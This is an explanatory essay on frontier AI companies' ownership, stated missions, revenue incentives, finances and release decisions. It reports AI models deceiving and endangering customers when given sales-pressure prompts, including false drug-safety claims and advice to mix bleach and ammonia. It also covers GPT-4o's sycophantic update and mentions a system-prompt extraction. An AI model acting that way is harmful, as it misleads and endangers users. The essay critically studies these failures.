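# AI companies: their incentives, their safety and revenue teams, and how to judge what they say

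## The companies and the reasons they give for building AI

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. There are few of them, mostly in the United States and China. Their best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. These companies also run most of the tests on their systems and publish most of what outsiders know about them, so anyone judging an AI product usually has to start with its maker's account. How far to rely on that account depends partly on who the maker is, where its money comes from and why it says it is building AI.

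### From model to product

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Engineers produce the weights by training the model rather than writing them by hand. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides training into two phases. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of raw text through the model, which picks up facts, styles and the ability to imitate many kinds of writer. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts that raw model until it behaves like an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Anthropic conceded that some fine-tuning probably has "surprising unintended consequences", which is one reason developers test the model next.

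Testers measure how capable the model is, whether it will help with something dangerous and how often it misleads people. Someone then decides whether to release it. A product team (the staff responsible for a product's use, growth and revenue) gives the model an interface, standing instructions, usage limits and a price. One model may be used in several products. The company keeps changing the model after release and sometimes withdraws it. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an older OpenAI statement, called for public standards on when to stop a training run, when to judge a model safe to release and when to pull one from use.

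A company may release a model long after training it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research before offering it to customers.

Companies release models in two main ways. Users of a hosted model send their requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, so the developer can change the model or switch it off. When a developer releases a model's weights for download (often called open weights), anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

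### Who builds AI

AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division, Microsoft's AI group and xAI belong to larger companies that earn most of their money from other businesses. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that SpaceX pitched itself to investors in 2026 as "an AI-focused space company". DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are the best-known Chinese developers that publish model weights. The table describes the companies as of early December 2026 and lists the parent's income for units of larger companies.

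| Developer | Owner | Main source of income | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private shareholders, among them the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft | Subscriptions and metered use | Mostly hosted; a few models as weights |
| Anthropic | Shareholders; on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Metered use and subscriptions | Hosted |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Advertising | Gemini hosted; smaller Gemma models as weights |
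| Meta | Its shareholders | Advertising | Assistants in its own apps; earlier Llama models as weights |
| Microsoft | Its shareholders | Software and cloud services | Hosted, including other developers' models |
| xAI | SpaceX, public since June 2026 | Satellite internet and launches | Grok hosted; some older versions as weights |
| DeepSeek | Private; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Its backers' money and metered use | Weights and hosted |
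| Moonshot | Private investors, including Alibaba | Investment, subscriptions and metered use | Weights and hosted |
| Alibaba | Its shareholders | Online retail and cloud services | Many Qwen models as weights; some hosted only |

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models through their clouds, so Google profits from the success of a company that competes with its own Gemini. Anthropic also depends on Amazon and Google, which are its largest suppliers of computing power. OpenAI's ownership is unusual too, because the nonprofit it grew out of held 26% of the company after its 2025 restructuring, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that opposed earlier versions of the restructuring plan.

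Firms that build on someone else's model are far more numerous than any of these. Examples include a start-up selling a tool that reviews contracts, a bank with a customer-service chatbot, and a consultancy that fits Claude into its clients' systems. These firms pay the developer for each use, or download published weights and run the model themselves. They choose the instructions, the interface and the customers, but had no part in the original training. With a hosted model, they usually learn about its faults from the developer or from their own users.

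### What the developers say they are for

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". In its Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and says that its primary duty is to humanity.

OpenAI's description of its mission has changed over the years. Fortune (2026) found that in its filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology. By the filing for 2024, only a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity remained, and Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, pointed out that it no longer mentioned safety. The governance scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune that boards will be hard to hold accountable for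 a goal their mission does not name. His point about accountability is fair, but the omission is weak evidence of what the company now believes, because OpenAI still professes the goal in *Built for broad benefit*, where it wrote that powerful systems must remain safe and subject to human control.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive gave a newer account in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He presented a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold its power in a decentralised way, and said OpenAI favours the second. He gave a belief in "universal prosperity" as the reason for moves that he admitted look weird, such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that these principles double as a rationale for the company's business decisions,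 and that Altman left out a third possibility, many competing providers. His text supports both criticisms. Neither shows that he is insincere, since someone who believed in universal prosperity through cheap AI would also want the computing power.

Anthropic's founders gave a more anxious reason. They wrote in 2023 that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and that they were not confident it would go well. Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which leaves the directors considerable room to decide what counts as responsible. (A company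 files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.)

What a company emphasizes changes with its audience. In 2023 Anthropic discussed at length the possibility that nobody can make advanced AI safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of the laboratories, found that the company's 2026 prospectus mentioned existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, only briefly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he argues that the company wants to claim a "Big Mission" while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

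The other developers have given briefer or vaguer reasons. DeepMind's founders set out to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems, and Google DeepMind now speaks of building AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Musk said he founded xAI to understand the universe. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta wants to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has promised a "humanist" superintelligence that stays under human control. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a primary goal, and DeepSeek's founder has said his company is driven largely by curiosity. These statements are broad enough to fit almost any AI development programme, so outsiders can seldom tell when a company has broken one.

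### The case for careful developers at the frontier

In its founding essay, Anthropic argues that an organisation worried about AI safety must develop frontier models of its own. The company holds that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that models behave differently as they grow. If future models are very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from such models. Anthropic also argues that customer access to another organisation's model is not enough, because researchers need the model itself to study its inner workings or retrain it.

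*The Checklist*, a planning essay by an Anthropic researcher, concludes that the company's safety work depends on keeping up, because a shortage of computing power or a botched training run would damage the research as well as the business. The argument usually also assumes that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better for cautious developers to lead than others. A Hacker News commenter, kouteiheika, mockingly quoted an Anthropic text making this point, and objected that the company also works with the US military and that the greater danger is a few rich owners keeping the technology to themselves.

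The most common objection is that a new frontier developer, whatever its intentions, is one more competitor that hires scarce researchers, draws in money and gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic recognised this danger in the same essay, writing that it must make every effort to avoid safety-motivated research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies.

Who is right depends on how far the frontier would have moved without Anthropic, which nobody can test, and on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic described a range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate ones, a large research effort can succeed. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. Frontier research is most useful in the intermediate scenarios. In the pessimistic ones, each more powerful model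 adds danger, and the company wrote that its job would then be to sound the alarm. But it also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a developer could keep building when it ought to stop. Anthropic's answer was to assume that the pessimistic case may be true until sufficient evidence rules it out, which leaves open what evidence is sufficient and who decides.

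Anthropic's conduct gives some support to each side. It held Claude back in 2022, which fits the argument well, and said it began deploying the model once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. By June 2026, Axios was placing Anthropic ahead of both OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because of its early focus on business customers. The research case is a reason to build models near the frontier, but defending the lead requires a further reason, such as the money or influence that leading brings.

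OpenAI makes a similar case for itself. In its Charter, which Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, the company states that it must be on the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Two developers who both reason this way end up competing with each other. To address this, OpenAI commits in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first, with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements.

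### Motives and incentives

People build AI because they believe in the mission, want money, are drawn to the scientific problem, or want status or power. One person can have all four motives, and a company employs many people; Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in mid-2026. These motives usually lead to the same decision. Training a larger model may advance the mission, raise revenue, answer a research question and make its builders important, so an outsider can infer almost nothing about a company's motives from its decision to train one.

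In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and that someone could enforce the deal. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. On that reading the post was a sales pitch, though someone who believed in the mission would have written the same thing. Because the proposal depended on others agreeing, Anthropic gave up nothing immediately by making it, which favours the critics a little. However, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its safety stance might bring "political backlash", a business risk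 that counts against the critics' reading. The evidence fits either reading or a mixture of the two.

Incentives are easier to establish than motives. An incentive is a feature of someone's situation that makes one choice more rewarding than another, in money or in anything else the person values. A developer that charges by usage earns more when customers use its models more. An employee with shares gains when the share price rises. An outsider can learn about such incentives from price lists, contracts and filings without judging the chief executive's character, and can then compare them with what the company does.

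Incentives affect sincere people too. Someone who believes that building AGI is necessary to make it benefit humanity needs money for computing power, and the investors or customers who provide that money have their own wishes. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest. It could have moved from being "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" to seeking a stock-market listing without anyone losing their belief in the mission.

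Incentives can also bias people's judgement. Safety tests often give ambiguous results, and a person whose colleagues, plans and savings depend on a release will find the reassuring interpretation easier to accept. Anthropic raised this possibility about its own forecast of rapid progress: "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development." People who interpret the evidence differently may leave the company or never join it, which strengthens the prevailing view even if everyone acts in good faith.

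Commercial incentives can also favour safety. Businesses do not want to buy a model that lies to them, and Anthropic has noted that training on human feedback, which it regards as safety research, also makes models more commercially valuable.

All this matters more because the public cannot inspect the models as closely as their makers can. Economists call this asymmetric information, meaning that a seller knows things about the product that the buyer cannot check. An AI developer knows which tests it ran, which results it left out, what its unreleased models can do, and how millions of people use its released ones. Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Anthropic generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, because it does not want to speed the field up, and OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its own publishing. But withholding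 research also protects trade secrets, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which purpose a company has in mind.

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose some of this. Anthropic's prospectus has 335 pages, 94 of them on risks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Its cover page states that the regulator does not vouch for any of it. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026, and Parekh reports that investors now expect it to list in 2027, so for now the public can examine only Anthropic's accounts in detail. Even a full prospectus only has to cover what bears on the value of the shares, so it may leave out some of the safety tests the developer ran.

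## How revenue and investment shape products

Someone other than the user often pays for a chatbot. A subscriber, a software firm, a bank's purchasing department and an advertiser want different things from the same model. AI developers tend to set features, usage limits, data policies and prices to suit the customers who bring in the most money.

### What different customers pay for

A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, so the developer's income depends on whether that person renews. The product team therefore works on whatever brings people back, such as a memory of earlier conversations. That memory also makes leaving harder, because a rival's chatbot starts without it. But every answer uses computing power, so a subscriber who asks ten questions a month is more profitable than one who asks a thousand. Companies respond with usage limits, more expensive plans for heavy users and cheaper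 models for easy questions. The main risk for users is that people also renew because they enjoy the answers, including flattering ones. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Software developers who build on a hosted model usually pay per token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, for what they send to the model and what it returns. They can test several models on the same task and often switch easily, so they favour models that are fast and reliable and that finish the work at a low price. This puts downward pressure on prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and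 third quarters of 2026. Charging per token also gives an AI company some reason to sell more tokens than a customer needs, for instance by letting a model reason at length about an easy problem. But according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, some organisations have already cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of its cost.

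Contracts with large organisations are now the most important source of revenue for both OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put businesses' share of Anthropic's revenue at 80% in June. OpenAI entered this market later. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site.

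Managers who sign such contracts may hardly use the product. They ask for a service that stays up, records of what employees do with it, and a promise that the developer will not train on the company's documents. Safety and sales can conflict over data, because a developer can search records of use for misuse, but customers with confidential files want it to keep as little as possible. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among the likely reasons for a weak third quarter, but he also blames several unpopular releases and a strong new model from OpenAI, so nobody can tell how much the retention rules reduced sales.

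A few customers are big enough to ask for changes to the product. At the end of September, Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, including about 250 that had brought in more than $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of roughly 900%, meaning the customers it had a year earlier were now paying about nine times as much.

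A large company can fund its AI unit for years from its other businesses. Alphabet earned $132 billion on revenue of $403 billion in its last financial year, and Microsoft earned $133.7 billion in the year to June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). An AI unit with that funding can give a product away or pursue research that has no customers yet. In return, it builds products that help the parent company. Google has put Gemini into its search engine, where it sells advertising, and Microsoft has put AI into the office software that companies already subscribe to. Executives at such a company may judge a model by its effect on search traffic or cloud sales, so the model's prices are a poor guide to their incentives.

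### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertisers pay for people's attention, and pay more when there is evidence that those people are about to buy something. OpenAI started selling ads in 2026, although Sam Altman had once called advertising a last resort.

In January OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States and published principles for it. The company promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not let them influence those answers. It also promised not to sell users' data or show their conversations to advertisers, and to let users turn off personalisation. OpenAI said that it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The test began in February with adults on the free version and the cheapest paid plan, while more expensive plans had no advertisements. OpenAI excluded users it believed were under 18 and kept advertisements away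 from sensitive topics such as health and politics.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the advertising system that OpenAI had built by October. Suppose a user asks how to take up running, mentions a sore knee and then asks about shoes. One model writes the answer, and a custom language model for advertising interprets what the user wants from several turns of the conversation. The advertising system then runs an auction among advertisers and places the winner's ad, which in OpenAI's original design appeared in a labelled space below the answer. Someone also has to decide whether the sore knee makes this a conversation about health. If it does, OpenAI's rules would exclude the ad and the company would earn nothing from it.

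On August 31, 2026, OpenAI announced that its advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so if OpenAI based the figure on a single month, it had taken in about $83 million that month. Days earlier, advertising agencies had been complaining on LinkedIn that the ads were not performing, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). The $1 billion is about 2% of the whole company's run rate a month later.

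If OpenAI keeps its promises, the separation removes the crudest pressure, because a shoe company cannot buy a recommendation inside an answer. But advertising revenue also depends on how many people use the free version, how often they return and how long they stay, and the model's answers affect all three. A product team could therefore raise advertising revenue by making the answers more engaging, even if the advertising system never changed them. OpenAI's principle about time spent addresses this danger but names only one measure. A team that aimed for more daily visits, or for more users returning the following week, would still comply with the principle's wording, and outsiders cannot see which measures the teams use.

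Advertising also still creates pressure over user data. Agencies that are unhappy with their results will want finer targeting, more prominent placement and better proof that an advertisement led to a sale. OpenAI could provide much of this without sharing any conversations, by making more use of the data it already holds about each user. Advertising is currently 2% of its revenue, so it can afford to refuse, but refusing would be harder if that share grew to a third.

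Anthropic mocked the change in a series of Super Bowl commercials (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic gets four-fifths of its revenue from businesses, so it gives up much less by refusing advertising than OpenAI would with its far larger free audience. Its stance is therefore weak evidence of better principles.

### Sales aims in a model's instructions

A business that builds a product on someone else's model has more direct influence over the answers than any advertiser, because the business writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested what happens when those instructions include the business's commercial aims.

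Petrova and Burden, researchers at the data company Prolific, wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, a model acted as a sales assistant with a list of products, and the products with the highest profit margins carried the greatest risk of harm to the customer. They ran every scenario at five levels of pressure. The neutral prompt mentioned no sales aims, the middle ones referred to sales targets, and the most extreme included the words "revenue is the only metric" and banned caveats that might make a buyer hesitate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer over several turns, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 (the assistant protected the customer) to 10 (it complied fully with the harmful aim). The researchers called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure.

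They tested eight models, most of them released in 2025. The table gives the share of catastrophic failures under the most extreme instructions.

| Model | Developer | All scenarios | Healthcare only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Alibaba | 27% | 39% |
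| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 41% | 54% |

The average score under neutral instructions was 1.08, close to the best possible, and it rose with the pressure. When a customer on blood thinners asked whether a supplement was safe, Grok 4.1 answered that there were no known interactions and discouraged the customer from seeing a doctor. In a retail scenario, Gemini 3 Pro recommended a $99.99 cleaner containing bleach and ammonia and gave instructions to pour it over every surface with the door closed. Its written reasoning had already described the mixture as potentially lethal.

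The paper's title refers to another finding. A model with a red line would resist more firmly when a customer's life was at stake than when the worst outcome was a bad purchase, but none of the eight models did so to a statistically significant degree. Five became more compliant as severity rose. Subject matter may explain part of this, since the healthcare scenarios had the highest average compliance and probably some of the highest severity ratings.

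Claude Opus 4.5 was both the judge and the best performer, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap between the Claude models and the others. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also graded 450 conversations from related scenarios, and both rated the Claude models higher by about the same margin as Claude did. Human graders agreed closely with Claude's scores on a sample of 100. The other limits are more serious. The customers were simulated, the conversations were all in English, and developers have since replaced most of these models. The harshest prompt is also close to an order to mislead people, which few businesses would put in writing. However, Grok 4.1 failed badly even under the mildest sales prompt, suggesting ways to market a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who die without insulin.

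The seller and the developer are both responsible for such failures, because the seller wrote the instructions and the developer trained a model that would follow them. A developer that charges per use is paid by the seller, not the seller's customer, so it has a commercial reason to make its models obey the seller. The results for Claude and GPT-5.2 are good evidence that a developer can sell to businesses and still train a model to refuse instructions like these.

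### Why safety can pay

A retailer whose chatbot's advice poisoned a customer would face lawsuits, lose sales and probably change suppliers. The risk of losing customers this way is the strongest commercial argument for safety, and it applies most directly to developers that depend on business contracts. A bank cannot build a customer service desk on a model that invents account rules, and a software firm cannot leave an agent running unattended overnight if it sometimes deletes files and reports success.

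The experiment partly fits this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on business customers for most of their revenue, and their models failed least. But eight models are too few to establish a cause. Google also sells to businesses on a large scale, and its Gemini failed in about a third of the scenarios.

Customers pay for the kinds of safety they can notice, such as protection against outages, wrong figures and leaked documents. They are much less likely to notice that a model would help a stranger attack a hospital's network, or that it behaves better when its makers are testing it, and most of any resulting harm would fall on other people. Some customers will pay for weaker safeguards, because a model that refuses legitimate requests wastes their time. Revenue from businesses is therefore a good reason to expect reliable products, but not protection against rare disasters or harm to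 outsiders.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances

Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from the amended S-1 it filed on November 2. They are unaudited, but securities law applies to them. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Its figures come from press reports about documents and remarks meant for investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) brings these reports together. The figures for capital raised come from Bloomberg's reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

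| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | Adjusted loss of $10.9 billion | Loss of $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Capital raised in 2026 | $122 billion in March | $65 billion in May; $81.3 billion in the November share sale |
| Value of the company at that time | $852 billion | $965 billion in May; $1.5 trillion in November |
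| Commitments, mostly for computing | No public filing | $895.4 billion |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the gap in revenue looks wider than it would under a single method. "Adjusted" results leave out pay in shares. OpenAI's came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界, citing the Wall Street Journal, and counting it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity. Excluding only that charge would turn its operating loss into a profit of about $1.4 billion.

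Anthropic's headline losses are far larger but much less informative. It lost $23.3 billion in the quarter after all items, but by Sacra's breakdown $21.9 billion of that was a non-cash revaluation, mainly of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, accounting rules require the company to record a loss on the notes, even though it has paid out no money. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash.

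Run rates can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI told investors in October that it had ended September with a run rate of roughly $50 billion a year, but four quarters like the one just finished would bring in $40 billion. Both figures can be right, because the run rate uses only the latest and best part of the quarter and assumes that customers will keep paying at that pace. According to Landymore, the October figure was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month before.

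### The pressure to grow

Computing power is the largest cost, and how a developer buys it affects how much freedom the developer has later. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Long contracts lower the hourly price of computing, but the company must pay even if customer demand falls short. By early November, Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of such payments, spread over roughly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments outside that total.

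Anthropic is due to pay its suppliers about $69.8 billion in the twelve months from the end of September, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the latest level would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than those payments, and Anthropic also has salaries to pay. Nearly half of its total commitment to suppliers falls due before the end of 2030, at an average of about $100 billion a year. To cover these payments from revenue, Anthropic will have to grow.

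Anthropic could get through a bad year. At the end of September it held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, not counting the share sale. Roughly $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions or allow it to withdraw. The investment firm InterCapital points out that either side can leave the $1.25 billion-a-month SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. The commitments therefore do not force Anthropic to release any particular model in any particular month, but they make a long slowdown expensive, because payments continue while idle computers earn nothing. They also give Anthropic a reason to favour products that use a lot of computing, such as agents that work for hours.

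OpenAI has also made large commitments. In a social media post in November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but that figure is now more than a year old and isn't directly comparable with those in Anthropic's filing. OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns, so it depends on investors more than Anthropic does. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's faster growth in the third quarter to new models, a bigger push into agents and aggressive price cuts. Cutting prices while making a loss is reasonable if investors value growth above profit, and OpenAI has good reason to show them a few strong quarters because it is preparing to sell shares in 2027.

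A company still faces pressure from investors after it sells its shares. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which is fast for almost any company, but it had grown by 144% in the quarter before. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors were already worried about the slowdown on November 19, the first day of trading. The five analysts who recommended the shares expected them to reach about $116 on average, compared with a sale price of $83. Investors who buy on such forecasts are paying for future growth, and an ordinary good result will disappoint them. Forrester expects Anthropic to have to choose between pursuing its research plans, perhaps at a loss, and delivering the results that public investors want.

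Employees who own shares feel this pressure too. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts employees' holdings at about $232 billion, or $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Holdings vary widely, and at least 400 early employees hold $100 million or more. The average also overstates what people will receive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) describes the total as a gross value, mostly of options, which employees must pay a set price to turn into shares. Even so, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper.

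The rules on selling shares give staff a financial interest in particular earnings results. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% once Anthropic has reported its earnings for 2026. Until then, anyone who argues for delaying a profitable release is arguing against their own financial interest and that of nearly all their colleagues. They may still speak up, since many joined when the shares were worth far less, and those who are already rich can afford to resign on principle.

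Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, cites a report that Amodei feared sudden wealth might distract staff from the safety mission. He and the other six founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. The pledge is a real sacrifice if they keep it, and it makes personal greed a less convincing explanation of what they do. But it does much less to reduce their interest in the share price, because founders who want to fund good causes have more to give away when the shares go up.

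## How a product release is decided

Pressure to grow affects users through particular decisions, such as which version of a chatbot to release. An unusually well-documented example is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. In November, the New York Times published an investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

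### From candidate versions to launch

To prepare an update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately and then combine them in a single model. In April they built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. The changes included better use of user feedback, better memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

Staff first ran automated evaluations, which scored each candidate's answers to fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. They also ran safety evaluations, which could block a launch. OpenAI wrote that these mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help, though staff also tested its answers about suicide and health. They measured invented facts and deception too, but mainly to track progress. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had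 built a test for it in 2022 and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior, already included an instruction not to flatter.

The few highest-scoring candidates went on to an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

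Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said it was controversial when OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, because until then staff had judged a system by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

The last check was what the company calls a "vibe check", in which Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH at length. The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language.

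OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back, which it said would have meant overriding good evaluations and a good A/B test "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It began launching HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman announced that the update had improved both "intelligence and personality".

Users immediately began posting absurd examples. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes one of the more worrying exchanges, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night and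 began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also too agreeable. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company's post-mortem described the restored model only as having "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH. Public ridicule had forced OpenAI to remove the most obvious flattery, but hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that still flattered them, though less.

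### How ratings rewarded flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each of the model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Each signal has a weight, so adding one reduces the relative influence of the others. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

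Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer might explain the flaw, and another might praise the plan. The user rates the answer right away, well before the business could fail, and may not know enough to see that the praise is wrong. If such users reward praise a little more often than criticism, training will make praise more likely for everyone. Ratings work much better when people can check an answer themselves, such as by running code. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

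Ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, and it suspected that changes that each looked beneficial had done harm together. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them, including an instruction to "match the user's vibe". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, confirmed that the update had launched with instructions that had unintended effects.

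OpenAI had relied on users' preferences well before April. GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons, in which ChatGPT showed people two answers and recorded which they preferred. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), quotes a person who worked on the model describing the resulting rise in daily users as "a 'wow' bump". A blog post of the same title by ziyunli quotes a further passage from the article, which reports that early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, and that some staff had warned that overusing the method could make the model unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had evidence before April that a model could become much more popular without becoming much more capable.

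### Whether anyone flagged the problem

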